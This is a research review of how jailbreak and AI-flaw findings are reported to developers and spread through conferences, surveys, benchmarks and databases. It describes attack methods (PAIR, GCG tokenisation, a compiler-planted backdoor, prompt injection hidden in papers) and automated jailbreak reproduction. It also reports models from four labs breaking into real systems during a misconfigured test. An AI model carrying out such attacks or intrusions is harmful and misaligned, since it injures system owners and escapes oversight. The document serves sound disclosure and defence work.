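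Whisper Leak is a privacy leak in the way companies send answers over a network, and the email attacks make an agent act against its user. Both have an obvious victim and cause the kind of harm security teams already deal with, so developers will probably respond less well to reports of jailbreaks than to these.

### Reports of jailbreaks

xAI (now SpaceXAI) had fixed Whisper Leak by August 2025, but it seems to have treated a jailbreak quite differently. That October, Barton-Cooper emailed its safety address about a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, and included screenshots of extremely dangerous answers. Barton-Cooper reports getting only an automatic reply. The response may have depended on who reported the flaw as well as on its type, because Microsoft was behind the earlier report and an individual sent this one.

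In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports getting no useful reply from Anthropic's official address and then writing to individual researchers there, one of whom answered. Rivasseau also reports that OpenAI replied within days and that Google did not reply.

Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could flag a particular bad answer but couldn't explain the method that produced it. The thumbs-down button also gave no sign that anyone had received the report.

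By one account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a real route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company chooses who may take part, requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and uses unpublished criteria to judge how serious each finding is. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, so a finding may go no further than the company that received it.

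Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic. The company set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over such a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to this outside pressure, because weapons-related jailbreaks are also dangerous but remain under the stricter rules.

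They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a record that the company knew of a danger could help people sue it. That is plausible, but companies would also fail to respond if nobody had time to read the reports. Their criticism relies partly on their own dealings with developers. They also have a professional interest in the matter, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

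### Weaknesses that researchers don't report

Researchers sometimes don't report a weakness to the developer. In *ADVERSA*, the independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and got past their refusals in 4 of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three companies, reasoning that the general approaches were already well known.

However, Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts because they might help attackers. If they would help attackers, they would probably also help developers, who could test or train against them. A developer may know about a type of jailbreak from the literature without knowing that its latest model is still vulnerable to it.

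*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives figures on disclosure in research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Its 2026 revision covers 54 papers that introduced such agents. Only one reported a new vulnerability in ordinary software, and its authors had told the vendor. In nine papers (17%), researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards so that it would help with hacking, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer. Researchers on three papers contacted developers about dangerous abilities they had seen, but not about bypassing safeguards.

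Some researchers may have sent a report without mentioning it in their paper, and some of the bypasses were probably too familiar to seem worth reporting. Researchers may also have seen the bypass as a tool for their experiment rather than a finding. Of the papers, 57% acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, but only 15% described a concrete measure against it.

Conference rules may change these habits. In 2026, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS all require or encourage coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities and may reject papers that break their ethics rules. It is less clear whether reviewers will count a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

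### One problem, four announcements

Even when every affected company hears about a problem, the public may get a confusing account of it. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case. In May 2026, the testing firm Irregular ran cybersecurity tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to OpenAI, its models had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, although their instructions described the test as a simulation. Models from all four companies broke into real systems.

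Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July. The developers disclosed them separately over the next seven weeks, with Google last, in September. The main cause was a single faulty test environment, but for a while people thought the incidents were separate breakouts by different models.

This was an accident during testing, not a jailbreak, and the private reporting seems to have worked. But nobody issued a joint announcement, as CERT/CC might have done for a software flaw. In the meantime, policymakers could easily have concluded that four companies had independently lost control of their models, which would be much more alarming than one badly configured test.

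### Proposals for a common system

In March 2025, 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled partly on the one for software. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the plan. Researchers would fill out a standard report that names the AI system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and states which of the developer's policies it violates. For bad answers, they would also state how often the problem occurs, which would help a developer tell a jailbreak that works on every attempt from one that worked once in 50.

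Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules for testing, because a company's terms of service may forbid the methods that testers use. Developers would also offer rewards for safety problems as well as security flaws. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need to act on it, including companies that build products on other companies' models.

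Parts of this plan now exist. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a free tool designed to send a single report to everyone concerned. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), examines 12 existing reporting systems and notes that the groups receiving reports rarely share them. The team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, according to the paper's summary for the ICML conference.

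At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from the tool. It can send reports to CERT/CC, whose experts can arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This is similar to the proposed coordination centre, but it works only if developers choose to respond.

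Piao and colleagues found some promise of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses and 18% of the others. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, however, its promise may not cover someone who reports one. The figures date from August 2025 at the latest, which is too early to show whether the proposal had any effect.

Developers have also begun to coordinate with each other. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share information about weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell how much members use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that information, and want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks and publish how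 long each developer takes to fix them.

### Security flaws and behavioural flaws

Researchers who find a weakness must decide whether to warn the developer privately and how long to wait before publishing. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a finding that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a finding first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

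Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, manipulating them or producing hate speech. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether the developer is likely to fix the problem soon and whether secrecy would protect anyone. If a chatbot gives bad advice to people in a mental-health crisis, for example, publishing at once would let them choose a safer product and would give attackers little they could use.

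This distinction is sensible, but universal jailbreaks are hard to classify under it. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, yet its definition requires that a vulnerability have a specific fix, and developers dispute whether jailbreaks have one. The rule works better if blocking the reported jailbreak counts as a fix, even when others remain. The policy is too new for anyone to know how developers will respond to its deadline.

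Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts from the developer to check the fix. For example, it might have 100 prompts that exploit the same weakness and hand over 80. If all 80 fail on the next model but 15 of the other 20 still work, the developer has mostly blocked particular prompts without removing the weakness.

### Holding back the details

Researchers must also decide how much to publish. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds the exact prompts, the code and even the names of the attacks it used. Published prompts save attackers work, and a developer can train a model on them to raise its score without making it more robust. MLCommons also treated publication as irreversible. All eight models it tested have downloadable weights, so a fix in a later version would not reach copies already downloaded.

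The drawback is that other researchers can't rerun the test or investigate odd results. For example, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to ordinary harmful requests. These models may be robust, they may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the automated judges may have made mistakes. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because MLCommons also withholds the judges' identities and instructions. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can ask for access, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

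Secrecy can also hinder people who protect potential victims. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. MLCommons withheld those results because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error, but it expects to publish them in future releases.

Other researchers differ in how much they withhold. Of the 54 papers on hacking agents, 27 came with public code or attack prompts, and only four had code that researchers explicitly withheld or restricted for security reasons. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, restricts its full transcripts to peer reviewers and affected companies. They can also get a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint of the archive that would reveal any later change to it. Owiredu-Ashley offers to share the withheld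 material with researchers who want to repeat the experiment.

These arrangements let some people check a result, but they favour researchers the owner knows or has reason to trust. Withholding details therefore probably slows the spread of findings most between communities that have little contact. It also makes defences harder to test. As Nasr and colleagues showed, a fair test needs an attack adapted to the defence, and adapting working code is much easier than writing an attack from a general description.

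The case for secrecy is strongest when an attack reveals how to make weapons or works on a model that nobody can patch, and much weaker when a developer has already blocked a jailbreak on a model it runs itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that non-disclosure agreements should cover only full prompts and harmful answers, and that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. A general description might help a vision or alignment researcher recognise a similar weakness in another system, though it often wouldn't be enough to reproduce the original attack.

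## Which conferences, surveys, benchmarks and databases carry findings across?

A private report of a weakness reaches one developer, or a few at most. Everyone else depends on joint conferences, surveys, benchmarks, databases and other public routes that gather findings from many places. How useful a route is depends on whose work it includes, how soon it adds new findings, whether anyone checks them, and who uses the result. There is much less evidence about who uses the results than about the other three factors.

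### A conference for several communities

Security and machine-learning researchers were meeting at joint workshops long before chatbots became popular. One of the oldest, AISec, takes place alongside the security conference ACM CCS. Nicole Nichols of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a keynote speaker at the 2025 edition, the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, had also co-chaired a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. For the 2020 ICLR workshop *Towards Trustworthy ML*, the organisers invited experts in machine learning, computer security, privacy and fairness. Like Gilmer's team two years earlier, they complained that much research dealt with problems that were mathematically convenient but hard to relate to threats against real systems.

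SaTML, the conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, grew out of such workshops. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) invited papers for the first edition and said the conference would help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". Wyllie (2024) reports in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* that Papernot was pleased that this community now had "its own home". Wyllie is one of Papernot's students, so this is a friendly account.

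Some of the work there would be hard to publish elsewhere. At the 2024 conference, Eleanor Clifford of Cambridge University presented a backdoor (a hidden way to make a model misbehave) that an attacker plants through the compiler, the software that translates a model's code into machine instructions. Someone who inspected only the training data would not find it, and a compiler expert might not think to look for it.

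But SaTML is small. It published 34 papers in 2024, about as many as Waseda University's list of adversarial-example papers gained every five days in August 2026.

The evidence of mixed authorship is limited too. In an unofficial copy of SaTML's *Program* for 2026, four of the first 15 papers have authors from both universities and companies, and two come entirely from Microsoft. One of the four, by researchers at Anthropic and several universities, is about collecting no more data than a task needs. Others cover fraud detection and training models across many organisations. Only three of the 15 mainly concern attacks on language models or defences against them, and none lists an author from an alignment non-profit. Company and university researchers evidently meet at SaTML, but these papers don't show that attack and alignment researchers do.

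Publication at these venues also takes months. The deadline for IEEE SaTML 2026 was 24 September 2025, six months before the conference. AISec's 2026 deadline was less than four months before the workshop. An important attack may spread well before then. PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another and improves them using the second model's replies, appeared as a preprint in October 2023. Other researchers published an extension, TAP, that December. The peer-reviewed version of PAIR appeared at SaTML in April 2025, about 16 months after TAP.

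Peer review is a useful check, but reviewers rarely rerun an attack. Kakkad's team surveyed 12 professionals and found one who followed SaTML papers, which is too few to show that the conference reaches industry.

### What surveys pick up

A survey saves readers from following every venue, but they see only what its authors searched for and kept. Mia and colleagues reduced 271 candidate attacks on language models and agents to 116, and 88 candidate defences to 63. They name AI, NLP and security venues among the places they searched, but no vision or multimedia venues. They could still have found vision and multimedia papers, because they also searched the libraries of the computing society ACM and the engineering society IEEE, which hold many of them. The search terms probably matter more. A multimedia paper with "LLM jailbreak" in its title would be easy to find, but one about "adversarial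 images" might not be.

Hong, Wu and colleagues collected 272 papers, up to May 2026, for their *SoK* on prompt security. They include work on the language parts of systems that also handle images, and they cite a 2024 ACM Multimedia paper on attacking vision-language models. But JailbreakDB, the prompt collection they released with the survey, holds only text, so it could not include that paper's images. Someone who uses it to test a safety filter will not learn how the filter handles images.

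JailbreakDB is also less comprehensive than its size suggests. Its 445,752 "jailbreak" prompts from 48 sources include harmful requests that use no trick. A separate label marks the prompts that do use one.

A third survey, the *SoK* on jailbreak robustness by Xu, Hu and colleagues, appeared at IEEE S&P in 2026. Its main tables list 34 attacks and 20 defences. One of the attacks is DAN, which chatbot users passed around online but the survey credits to a 2024 paper. This suggests that hobbyists' findings get into academic surveys only after a researcher writes a paper about them.

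Surveys can reach readers quickly. Mia's team last updated its search in August 2026 and published in September. Xu's survey took longer, and all ten models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

The surveys also draw on each other. Hong's team started partly from earlier surveys and reading lists, and Mia's team followed citations from them. Both discuss the survey by Xu's team. This is the clearest evidence that anyone uses these surveys, but it also means that an omission in one can spread to others. If three surveys leave out an attack, two may have repeated the first one's oversight, rather than all three having separately judged the attack unimportant.

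All three teams also ran some of the attacks and defences themselves:

| Survey | What it collected | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mia and colleagues | 116 attacks, 63 defences | 12 attacks and 16 defences, on 2 models |
| *SoK* on prompt security | 272 papers | 20 attacks and 9 defences, on 11 models |
| *SoK* on jailbreak robustness | 34 attacks, 20 defences | 13 attacks and 5 defences, on 10 models |

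These tests cover a minority of the attacks, but they revealed problems that a summary of published results would miss. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, a filter called Prompt Guard stopped every attack, but it also rejected all 250 harmless prompts in a separate test. A chatbot that used it this way would be useless, yet a survey that only copied success rates might have ranked the filter first.

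Hong's team found that jailbreaks can fail because a model doesn't understand them. Ministral-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 55% of harmful requests when asked plainly, but to only 25% on average when the team used jailbreaks, in some cases because it failed to understand the rewritten request. Such a model isn't necessarily robust, and a more capable successor might understand the same jailbreak.

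Xu's team argues that most earlier work depends too heavily on success rates. According to the text of the *SoK*, 20 of 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks assessed attacks only by success rate, though its comparison table shows 18. The other eight or ten also considered factors such as an attack's cost or whether it transfers to other models, which a developer needs to know before deciding how urgently to respond.

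### Reports and newsletters

Policymakers and alignment researchers are less likely to read a 50-page security survey than sources written for them, such as the *International AI Safety Report* and Arb Research's shallow review. The report and the review each come out about once a year. If relevant papers appear evenly over the year the shallow review covers, they come out an average of six months before that year even ends. Neither publication tests the attacks it mentions.

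Surveys are good at placing a finding in context, but they can leave out important details. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, introduces jailbreaks through text examples alone. Many governments back the report, which shows that it is meant for officials, but there seems to be no evidence on whether its account of jailbreaks has led them to change a policy.

Newsletters are much faster, since an editor can mention a preprint within days. But coverage depends heavily on what the editor happens to notice, and editors rarely test the findings they mention. Arb Research searched newsletters for its review, so an editor's choice can influence a reading list published months later.

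### Nearly 4,000 papers read by Claude

A former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety tried to deal with the volume of papers by having Anthropic's Claude read them. The trader first asked Claude for as many AI safety papers, and lists of such papers, as it could find, which produced about 350. The trader then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers, and anyone can suggest additions.

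The three-citation rule favours papers with ties to the safety literature. Suppose two teams discover similar image attacks on chatbots. One knows the alignment literature and cites five of the 350 starting papers, so its paper gets in. The other works in a vision laboratory and cites only one, so its paper never reaches Claude. The database is therefore a poor way to find work that safety researchers have missed, though it is a good guide to what they have been discussing.

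Older papers are also more likely to be missed, because they can't cite starting papers that didn't exist yet. In an invented example where a relevant paper has a 2% chance of citing each available starting paper, the chance that it cites at least three is 97% if all 350 are available and 8% if only 50 are. The example assumes that citations are independent, which real ones aren't, but the database's creator also suspects that the database is missing papers from 2020 and 2021.

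It also leaves out most blog posts and other work that isn't on arXiv. Soon after the launch, readers pointed out that research from two interpretability websites was missing. One reader also objected that the single category for adversarial robustness mixed jailbreaks that need access to a model's inner workings with those that don't. A developer deciding which attacks to test would want to know the difference.

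The creator concluded that most of the papers in the literature are not substantive, because their authors are trying to advance academic careers rather than make an AI catastrophe less likely. This is one newcomer's impression after about a month, but it fits with the finding by Iyer's team that most attacks in recent papers were already known.

If most papers add little, filtering them saves readers a lot of time. Reading 4,000 papers at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. But a paper's value depends on the reader's purpose. A slightly altered version of a known jailbreak may teach an alignment theorist nothing but still matter to a developer whose model is vulnerable to it. Claude's ratings of novelty and usefulness don't resolve this problem, and the creator advises against putting much weight on them.

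Claude set aside about 5,000 of the 8,000 papers. An expert could fairly easily estimate what this filter loses by reading 100 of those 5,000, chosen at random. If three reported findings that alignment researchers should know about, that would suggest roughly 150 such papers among the 5,000. This check would miss papers that the three-citation rule had already excluded, so the expert should also sample recent work from vision and security conferences.

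### From shared tests to automatic reproduction

Benchmarks, unlike surveys and reading lists, turn a finding into a test that other people can run. Two of the most influential for jailbreaks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, date from 2024. HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 32 models. JailbreakBench started with four attacks and four models, but it also compared five defences and kept a public leaderboard, according to the comparison in the *SoK* on prompt security. Hong's team later took its test requests from these two benchmarks and a third.

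Researchers have been less willing to use shared attack code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, reports that few had adopted earlier frameworks for running attacks, and that many new papers still came with their own code. This makes errors more likely to go unnoticed.

One such error concerns tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Some attacks search directly for a harmful sequence of tokens, but some sequences don't match any text a user can type. Suppose an attack needs the token "note" followed by the token "book". If the model's software always turns these letters into the single token "notebook", the attack will fail when a user types it.

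Earlier tools checked the attacker's text separately, so they missed tokens that merge where that text meets the rest of the conversation. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of GCG, the automated jailbreak from 2023, the new check ruled out 2% more of the candidate prompts than the older one and affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections, it raised GCG's measured success rate on some models by up to 28%. Earlier tests may therefore have made some models look more robust than they were.

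The toolbox includes 12 attacks and 13 judges, and it focuses on models with downloadable weights. Someone still has to add each new attack by hand.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues automated that last step in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026). In their system, one AI model turns a jailbreak paper into a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and sends it back if something is missing. The system then runs the attack under the paper's own test conditions as far as possible. If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another AI agent looks for the cause and tries once more.

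The team reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers this way, taking an average of 28 minutes for each. The team says that attacks engineers add to a benchmark by hand arrive weeks or months after publication. The average absolute difference between the reproduced and published success rates was 5.7 percentage points (the rates in the paper's table give 5.9). Eighteen of the 30 reproduced rates were within five points of the published ones, and the largest differences were 16 points below and 20 points above.

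The results are impressive, but they make the reproductions look slightly more faithful than they are. The extra attempt happens only when an attack does much worse than reported, but an attack that beats its published rate by 20 points isn't an exact copy either. In that case, the system's version retried more persistently than the original.

Published code helped the system a great deal. Based on the paper's table, the 22 attacks with usable code averaged 2 points above their published success rates, while the eight rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below. In a direct comparison on five attacks, giving the system the original code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. Withholding code therefore still makes an attack harder to reproduce, but does not prevent reproduction.

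A large collection of attacks also shows how misleading a small test can be. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, completely resisted 15 of the 30 attacks, and the average success rate was only 9%. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. A tester who picked three attacks at random would have an 81% chance of missing both.

So far the system covers only part of the literature. Fang and colleagues used only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful text requests, and left out attacks that use images or need full access to a model's inner workings. Someone would have to add a jailbreak from a vision conference or a blog post by hand. Coverage differs so much between tools that *Jailbreak Foundry* and *AdversariaLLM* share only one attack, PAIR.

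Some delay also remains. The newest attack in the set dates from December 2025, while the current version of the paper dates from July 2026. Writing the code takes half an hour, but someone must first choose which paper to implement and start the process. The team hopes to automate these steps too.

Such a system could help criminals as much as developers. The team acknowledges that the system makes known attacks easier to reproduce and run in large numbers. Its members call for responsible release practices in their impact statement but don't specify any, and the code is public. The added danger is probably small for attacks that already had working code, but it is greater for those that had only been described, especially if the developer of a vulnerable model hasn't responded yet. MLCommons, by contrast, withheld its attacks.

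An author could also attack the system by hiding a prompt injection in a paper or its code to influence the AI models that read it. Fang and colleagues want future versions to treat both papers and code as untrusted. The same risk applies to any database that uses a language model to read papers.

### Public databases and taxonomies

Security teams have long used public catalogues to keep track of weaknesses in ordinary software, and several organisations now keep catalogues for AI:

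- NIST's taxonomy of attacks, whose 2025 edition replaced one from January 2024, defines broad classes of attack and the terms for them.
- MITRE ATLAS, from an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, arranges attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. It also has case studies.
- The OWASP list, from a non-profit devoted to software security, gives the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and treats jailbreaks as a form of it.
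- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is a volunteer project that records particular failures, including biased behaviour as well as security flaws.
- Promptfoo's database of language-model vulnerabilities is run by a vendor. Its entries draw largely on research papers, and Promptfoo sells tools for testing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious.

The first three mostly carry across categories of vulnerability. A bank that reads the OWASP list will learn that a document can contain hidden instructions for its chatbot. To find out whether its own chatbot would follow them, the bank needs specific examples, which are more likely to come from a benchmark or a database of particular findings. But broad categories stay accurate longer. A list that includes "prompt injection" is still correct after developers have blocked every example its authors had in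 mind.

Researchers use these taxonomies. The *SoK* on prompt security cites a 2026 review of defences that extends NIST's categories. Mia and colleagues describe TrinityGuard, a monitoring tool for groups of AI agents, which organises risks using a scheme based on OWASP's. Both examples come from research, so they don't show that ordinary firms use the lists to protect their products.

Firms may also find it hard to act on what they read. Balagafsheh, Dehghantanha and Zarrinkalam, whose study is in SaTML's 2026 program, interviewed 20 chief information security officers in Canada. The officers found current frameworks strong on principles but weak on procedures. Few of their teams had tools to monitor the prompts their AI systems received or the actions those systems took, so a firm could know about prompt injection and still miss an attack.

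Privacy rules are another obstacle, even inside a single company. In another paper on the program, Gill, Isak and Dressman of Microsoft explain that one AI service may detect an attack but be unable to warn the company's other services, because the attack is part of a user's private prompt. They propose sharing a fingerprint of the prompt instead. Their system removes personal details, converts the prompt's meaning into a short string of ones and zeros, and adds random noise. Other services can then look for prompts with similar fingerprints. On a scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older one.

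A similar system might let rival developers warn each other about jailbreaks without publishing them. But it would work best for variants of a known attack, and researchers in other fields would learn almost nothing from it.

The table below compares these routes on the four tests.

| Route | Whose work it includes | Speed | Checking | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML and joint workshops | Security, machine learning, privacy and fairness | Four to six months from deadline to event | Peer review | Academics and some company researchers |
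| The three SoKs | Mainly AI, NLP and security, with some multimodal work | From a month after the last search to a year or more | Each team ran 12 to 20 attacks | Authors of later surveys |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A wide range of AI research | About once a year | Expert review, but no attack tests | Written for governments; effect on policy unclear |
| Shallow review | Mainly alignment | About once a year | No attack tests | Unclear |
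| Newsletters | Whatever the editor notices | Days or weeks | Little | Arb Research, for its review |
| Claude-read database | Papers that cite the safety literature | Depends on updates | Claude reads papers but doesn't test attacks | Its creator |
| HarmBench and JailbreakBench | Mainly text jailbreaks from machine learning and NLP | Slow, since people add attacks by hand | Runs attacks under common rules | Many researchers |
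| *AdversariaLLM* | Text attacks, mostly on open-weight models | Slow, for the same reason | Corrects errors and reruns attacks | Unclear |
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | Papers that use either of two sets of text requests | 28 minutes, once someone picks a paper | Compares results with published rates | Unclear |
| NIST taxonomy | Research, industry and government | More than a year between the last two editions | Expert review | Researchers |
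| MITRE ATLAS | Security research and real incidents | Updates between editions | Editorial review | Unclear |
| OWASP list | Mainly security practitioners | New editions every year or two | Expert review | Researchers; use by firms unclear |
| AVID | Reports from researchers and the public | Depends on volunteers | Editorial review | Unclear |
| Promptfoo's database | Mainly research papers | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Unclear |
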